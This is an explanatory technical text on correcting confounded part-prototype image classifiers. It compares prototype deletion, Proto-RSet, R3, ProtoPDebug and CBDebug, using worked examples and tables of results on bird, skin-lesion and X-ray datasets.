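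None of these experiments had users correct a network based on its heatmaps. Ross and colleagues already knew where the gray squares were, and the radiologist marked the edges of masses instead of responding to what a network had highlighted. The comparison of ProtoPDebug with IAIA-BL therefore tested two forms of feedback supplied by the researchers, not how well users can correct a network with prototypes or saliency maps. A person looking at a Grad-CAM heatmap could also click on a patch of sea, perhaps as quickly as the participants judged prototypes, but whether an ordinary network could learn as much from that click is unknown.

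## Does removing a prototype remove the confound?

Removing a bad prototype is quicker than retraining with ProtoPDebug. The developer keeps the trained network and sets every weight between that prototype and the classes to zero. The network still computes the prototype's similarity score, but the score no longer counts toward any class.

In the toy network, deleting the sea prototype corrects the mistake on the crow photographed over water. The gull total for that photograph falls from 5.30 to 0.69, below the crow total of 3.09. But the deletion leaves gulls with one prototype and crows with two. Suppose a gull has turned its head, so that the gull head prototype matches it at a squared distance of 0.5 and scores 1.10. If both crow prototypes match the bird weakly, at 0.69 each, the crow total is 1.39 and the network calls the gull a crow. Doubling the weight of the gull head prototype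 would raise its contribution to 2.20 and fix this mistake, and the network would still classify the two crow photographs correctly.

Enouen and Galhotra describe this loss of performance as one of two ways deletion can fail. The other is that the remaining prototypes may partly encode the same confound, which would let the network keep relying on it.

### Switching off prototypes in PIP-Net

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues tested plain deletion on medical images. PIP-Net gives each prototype a score between 0 and 1 for how clearly it is present, multiplies the scores by weights that can't be negative, and adds up the results for each class. Most weights are zero. If the network finds no relevant prototype in an image, every class gets a total of zero and the network abstains.

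One of their networks classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Half of the benign lesions in the dataset appear next to colored patches used for calibrating the camera, and none of the malignant ones do. Using existing masks of the patches, the researchers found 43 prototypes that often responded to them. They set the weights of these prototypes to zero, which reduced the number in use from 113 to 75. They also pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions to see whether the network would change its answer. It classified the following shares correctly:

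| Test photographs | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All unaltered photographs | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a patch pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

Before the deletion, pasting in a patch made the network call almost every malignant lesion benign. Afterward, the patch made a difference of less than four points. The ordinary test set did not show this improvement, and someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that the deletion had done slight harm. Patches in that set appear only beside benign lesions, where relying on them gives the right answer.

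Deletion probably worked well here because a colored patch occupies its own part of the image and the network had plenty of other prototypes. In benign photographs with a patch, the average number of prototypes found fell from 13.6 to 2.6, but the network still classified nearly all of these photographs correctly. The experiment doesn't show that people could have found the 43 prototypes, because they were identified using masks. Nauta and colleagues expect that a person could find them, because PIP-Net uses so few prototypes.

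The researchers did find a second confound by eye, in a network that detects hip fractures. Of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence for a fracture, 20 responded only to one kind of X-ray view. The hospital takes this view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, and such patients often have a broken hip. After the researchers switched off these prototypes, the network found no evidence in about half of the images with that view and abstained. Abstaining is safer than diagnosing a fracture from the type of view, but it leaves the doctor without help for those patients. To help with them, the network would need to learn what their fractures look like, which it can't do just by having prototypes removed.

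Simply deleting a prototype is still a standard remedy. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a November survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, cites PIP-Net's zeroed weights as its example of pruning. It describes reliance on confounds such as text markers and image edges as a main reason models fail when moved to another hospital.

### Searching the nearly optimal last layers

Donnelly and colleagues developed Proto-RSet to adjust the weights of the last layer whenever a user removes a prototype. The backbone and the prototypes stay frozen. Many different last layers usually classify the training images about equally well. Proto-RSet searches this collection of nearly optimal models, called a Rashomon set, for a last layer that does not use the unwanted prototype.

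The method starts from a trained ProtoPNet and finds w\*, the list of last-layer weights with the lowest training loss. It lets each prototype count only toward its own class, so a standard network for CUB has 2,000 weights to consider instead of 400,000. Near the best weights, it approximates the loss of any other list w by

loss(w) ≈ loss(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from w\*, separately or together. The formula has no first-derivative term because the slope is zero at the minimum. All weight settings whose approximate loss is below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, centered on w\*.

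Removing prototype j means requiring its weight to be zero. The lists of weights that meet this requirement form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of possible weights. If the hyperplane cuts the ellipsoid of acceptable weights, the overlap is a smaller ellipsoid. Proto-RSet takes the new weights from this overlap, and the user can then remove another prototype. If the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid, every acceptable last layer uses the prototype, so the software does not allow its removal.

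Suppose a class has two prototypes with best weights (2, 1), and

H = [[0.04, 0.02], [0.02, 0.04]]

If the first weight changes by a and the second by b, the loss rises by

0.02a² + 0.02ab + 0.02b²

Removing the first prototype sets a = −2. If the second weight stays at 1, b = 0 and the loss rises by 0.08. If the second weight increases to 2, b = 1 and the loss rises by only 0.08 − 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, the smallest possible increase. Proto-RSet can therefore remove the prototype with a tolerance of 0.07, but only by also raising the other weight, and it cannot remove the prototype at all with a tolerance of 0.05.

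The adjustments can be large. When the researchers removed one prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, another prototype's weight rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

### What the participants removed

To test Proto-RSet with laypeople, Donnelly and colleagues added colored squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species in CUB, with a different color for each species. They trained a ProtoPNet on the modified dataset and asked people on Prolific to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, the 31 people in the analysis removed 80.8 prototypes and took 33.6 minutes to produce a corrected model.

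The researchers then applied each person's choices with four methods. The table gives averages and standard deviations:

| Method | Computing time in minutes | Change in validation accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Deletion and retraining of the last layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

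Proto-RSet avoided almost all of the damage that plain deletion caused, and it ran about 45 times faster than ProtoPDebug. ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its standard deviation was more than ten points, so some people's feedback led to a much worse network.

Proto-RSet's advantage over retraining only the last layer is smaller. Accuracy was practically the same and the time saved was about six minutes, though an instant response matters to someone removing prototypes one at a time. The retraining method in the table also discourages the use of removed prototypes without forbidding it, so they can regain some weight. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed up to 100 random prototypes from networks for birds, cars and dogs. Accuracy held up both with Proto-RSet and when they fixed the removed weights at zero and refitted the others. The ellipsoid's main benefits are therefore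 speed and the ability to detect when a removal would harm performance too much.

The average of 80.8 removals is surprisingly high, given that the researchers had identified only 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes as clearly confounded. Most of the extra removals probably came from photographs that contained a square, since the study rejected anyone who removed more than two prototypes from photographs without one. Some of the extra prototypes may have been borderline cases. Others may have shown useful parts of the bird, and losing them may be part of why plain deletion reduced accuracy so much.

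The participants were also a selected group. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20 for removing too many unaffected prototypes or for finding no more than two of the 27 affected ones. Only four people earned the bonus for correcting every error within half an hour. Everyone knew in advance to look for colored squares.

The researchers picked a random participant who had found all 27 and counted the prototypes that still focused mostly on a square. With Proto-RSet, seven remained that the participant had overlooked and could have removed. ProtoPDebug's network still used 21 despite the feedback. These prototypes made up 0.5 percent of the Proto-RSet network's total and 6.3 percent of ProtoPDebug's, which implies that ProtoPDebug's network used only about 330 prototypes, compared with about 1,400 for Proto-RSet.

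### Why clean photographs can hide a surviving confound

The validation photographs contained no squares, so the accuracy figures show how well each network identifies birds without the confound, but not whether a square could still mislead it. In training, orange squares were paired with the rhinoceros auklet. A network that still called any bird beside an orange square a rhinoceros auklet would lose no accuracy on the validation photographs. Donnelly and colleagues report no test for this, which would require pasting orange squares onto photographs of other species, as Nauta and colleagues pasted patches beside malignant lesions.

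Testing a network on photographs without the squares can show whether it has learned to recognize the birds themselves. If the squares had kept it from learning useful features, a full repair should have raised accuracy, as ProtoPDebug did in Bontempelli and colleagues' smaller experiment with squares. Proto-RSet left accuracy almost unchanged. It can stop the network from using a square as evidence, but it can't add features that the frozen backbone never learned.

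The frozen backbone can also preserve the confound, because the vector for one region depends partly on its surroundings. Suppose the toy network's gull head came from a photograph over water, and its vector encodes some of the sea around the head. When the crow is over water, the squared distance to this prototype might be 0.1 instead of 1, which raises the score from 0.69 to 2.40. The crow still wins by 3.09 to 2.40 after the sea prototype is removed. But if the software has doubled the weight of the gull's head to make up for the deletion, the gull gets 4.80 and the network again mistakes the crow for a gull.

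Reweighting the remaining prototypes could undo some of the benefit of deleting one. Proto-RSet keeps the training loss low, and if the training photographs are confounded, the weights that do this best may favor prototypes that carry traces of the same confound. A person reviewing such a prototype would see, for example, a gull's head and have no reason to remove it.

### When the software refuses a removal

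In a second test, Donnelly and colleagues used Proto-RSet themselves on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. Ten of its 21 prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and test accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 percent. It blocked the removal of the tenth, which appeared to be confounded. When the researchers removed that prototype anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent.

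The paper presents this refusal as the software preventing a harmful change, and a user would certainly want to know about a loss of 12.5 points. But the refusal doesn't show that the prototype was medically relevant. If a network depends heavily on a confound that also appears in the test images, removing it will reduce test accuracy even when the removal is right. A refusal shows that the network relies on the prototype to do well on data like its training data, which could be a reason to worry about the prototype rather than keep it.

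A later step in the same case supports this reading. The researchers added 25 new prototypes by encoding randomly chosen patches of training images. They then removed the nine that showed mostly background, along with all ten original targets. The resulting network had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original, 70.4 percent. The tenth prototype had been indispensable only because the network had too few alternatives. However, the new prototypes came from the same frozen backbone, and some may still encode a confound that their appearance doesn't reveal.

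In most experiments, Proto-RSet accepted any last layer whose training loss was at most 1.1 times the minimum. For the study with colored squares, the researchers, who knew about the squares, raised the limit to 1.2 times because training loss is a less accurate guide when the training data are confounded. A user who doesn't know about a confound has no reason to raise the limit, so the software may block the removals that matter most.

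### Replacing prototypes with ones that people rate highly

*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) presents R3, a method that replaces bad prototypes instead of only removing them. R3 first trains a reward model, a separate network that predicts how well people would rate a heatmap of where a prototype responds on a bird photograph. To train and test it, the researchers had crowd workers rate 700 heatmaps, with six workers for each. The ratings ran from 1 if the highlighted area missed the bird to 5 if it lay almost entirely on it, and workers could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the body part was. The model was trained on 500 of the heatmaps. In 90 percent of pairs drawn from the rest, it correctly predicted which heatmap people preferred.

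R3 uses these predicted ratings, or rewards, in two ways. It gradually moves a mediocre prototype to increase the sum of

reward / (100d² + 1)

over the training images of its class, where d² is the squared distance from the prototype to the closest region of the image. Images in which the prototype highlights the bird have a high reward and pull it more strongly. This doesn't help a prototype that highlights the sea in every photograph, because all its rewards are low. R3 replaces such a prototype with random patches from its class until one earns a high enough average reward. Finally, it retrains the whole network with ProtoPNet's usual loss.

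With a 34-layer backbone, changing the prototypes alone cut accuracy on CUB from 78.7 to 58.1 percent, and retraining then raised it to 80.2 percent. Across six versions of the network, accuracy after retraining ranged from 0.3 points below the original to 2.0 points above it. On average, the share of a prototype's strongest response that fell on the bird rose from 73 to 87 percent, and retraining did not reverse this gain.

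Li and colleagues infer that accuracy and interpretability conflict only until debugging removes the shortcuts. The results fit this inference but do not establish it. The test photographs show birds against the same kinds of background as the training photographs, and the final retraining doesn't penalize the use of background. Some of the recovered accuracy could therefore come from traces of background encoded in patches that show the bird. Pasting birds onto the backgrounds of other species, as Bontempelli and colleagues did, would show whether the network still relied on the background.

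The reward model also scores a prototype mainly on whether it highlights the bird, so a prototype that responds to compressed feathers, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, could get a high reward. Li and colleagues warn that people may also make the opposite mistake and reject features, such as texture or contrast, that look confusing but help to identify a species.

### Accuracy where the background is misleading

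The 2025 study by Enouen and Galhotra measured accuracy on images where the confound is reversed. In their first dataset, Waterbirds, 95 percent of the training photographs show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. The second dataset shows cats and dogs, and its confound is whether the setting is indoors or outdoors.

Six graduate students in computer science reviewed PIP-Nets for both datasets and flagged prototypes that did not focus on the animal. They also reviewed a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image for concepts described in words, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and uses the scores to choose a class. The measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and background. This is usually a rare combination, such as a waterbird on land, in which the usual background is missing and the actual one suggests the wrong class.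 The averages were:

| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Concept model, birds | Concept model, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | not applicable | not applicable |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

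Removing the flagged prototypes improved PIP-Net by only about 2.5 points on each dataset. On birds, that is roughly 1.4 standard errors, assuming independent runs, so the true effect could be zero. CBDebug, which gives more weight to training images that contradict the confound, gained 7.5 points on birds. Average accuracy rose only from 92.3 to 93.7 percent, so it would have hidden most of this difference.

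Removing concepts made the concept model perform much worse. The researchers suspect that too few concepts remained, because the model used only about 10 to 30, compared with 100 to 200 prototypes in PIP-Net. The drop in performance varied greatly between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 15 points on each dataset.

Ordinary retraining after removal can bring a confound back. The cat and dog model's original concepts included "bookcase", a sign of an indoor setting, and the retrained model used "bedroom" instead. In the bird model, "water" and "bamboo" replaced background concepts that users had removed. Retraining changed only this model's last layer and left the backbone frozen, so the confound came back through concepts that were already available. Proto-RSet could have the same problem, because it also chooses new weights by their performance on confounded data. CBDebug made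 the background less useful as a clue, and its bird model's top concepts were bird parts.

ProtoPDebug performed poorly on PIP-Net, although Bontempelli and colleagues found improvements when they used it on ProtoPNet. The method may not transfer well to PIP-Net. The comparison doesn't show whether it would also have failed on a ProtoPNet trained on the same photographs.

Modest gains were also possible without human feedback. *Learning from Failure*, an automatic method that uses a biased model's mistakes to find images that contradict a confound, reached 75.4 percent on birds and 56.0 percent on cats and dogs. That is slightly better than removing the prototypes that users had flagged, but worse than CBDebug by four points on birds and just over one on cats and dogs.

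Deletion can also remove useful features when a prototype mixes the animal with its surroundings. Pairs of users agreed on 97.9 percent of PIP-Net's bird prototypes but only 82.4 percent of those for cats and dogs, which were less clearly separated into distinct parts. If a prototype responds to both a cat's ear and a sofa, the user must either keep the confound or lose the ear along with it. Michalski and colleagues have a method for splitting prototypes that could let the user delete only the sofa, but they did not test whether splitting helps to remove a confound.

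### What remains after the errors disappear

A network can stop making mistakes based on the background while its backbone still encodes the background. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, examined this in ordinary networks after seven attempts to reduce their reliance on a confound. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier to tell land backgrounds from water backgrounds using only the network's internal features for birds of the same class. The classifier was right 85.0 percent of the time for the original network and 84.6 percent on average for the seven corrected ones, so the corrections had removed almost none of the information about the background.

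That information does no harm if the last layer doesn't use it. DFR, one of the seven methods, retrains only the last layer, as Proto-RSet does, but it uses data in which the background doesn't predict the class. In Lu and Ji's tests, DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 11.8 to 81.3 percent, so a method can greatly reduce the effect of a confound without changing the backbone. Proto-RSet might resist confounds much better if it measured loss on a small set of images without the confound instead of on the original training set.

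Lu and Ji also tested whether a last layer had stopped using the background. For each class, they calculated the average difference in features between images with one background and images with the other. They then tripled each test image's deviation from its class average in that direction and passed the altered features to the same last layer. If background-based mistakes returned, the last layer had still been sensitive to the background. Networks retrained from the start on balanced data were the most resistant. DFR was often fairly resistant, though not on every dataset. The mistakes frequently returned with four methods adapted from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something.

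The procedure exaggerates the background beyond what real photographs may contain, so a relapse doesn't mean the network would fail in ordinary use. But it can reveal a dependence on the background that doesn't show up in normal accuracy figures. Developers could run a similar check on a part-prototype network after deleting prototypes, but they would need images labeled for the confound, so they could only check for confounds that someone had already found.
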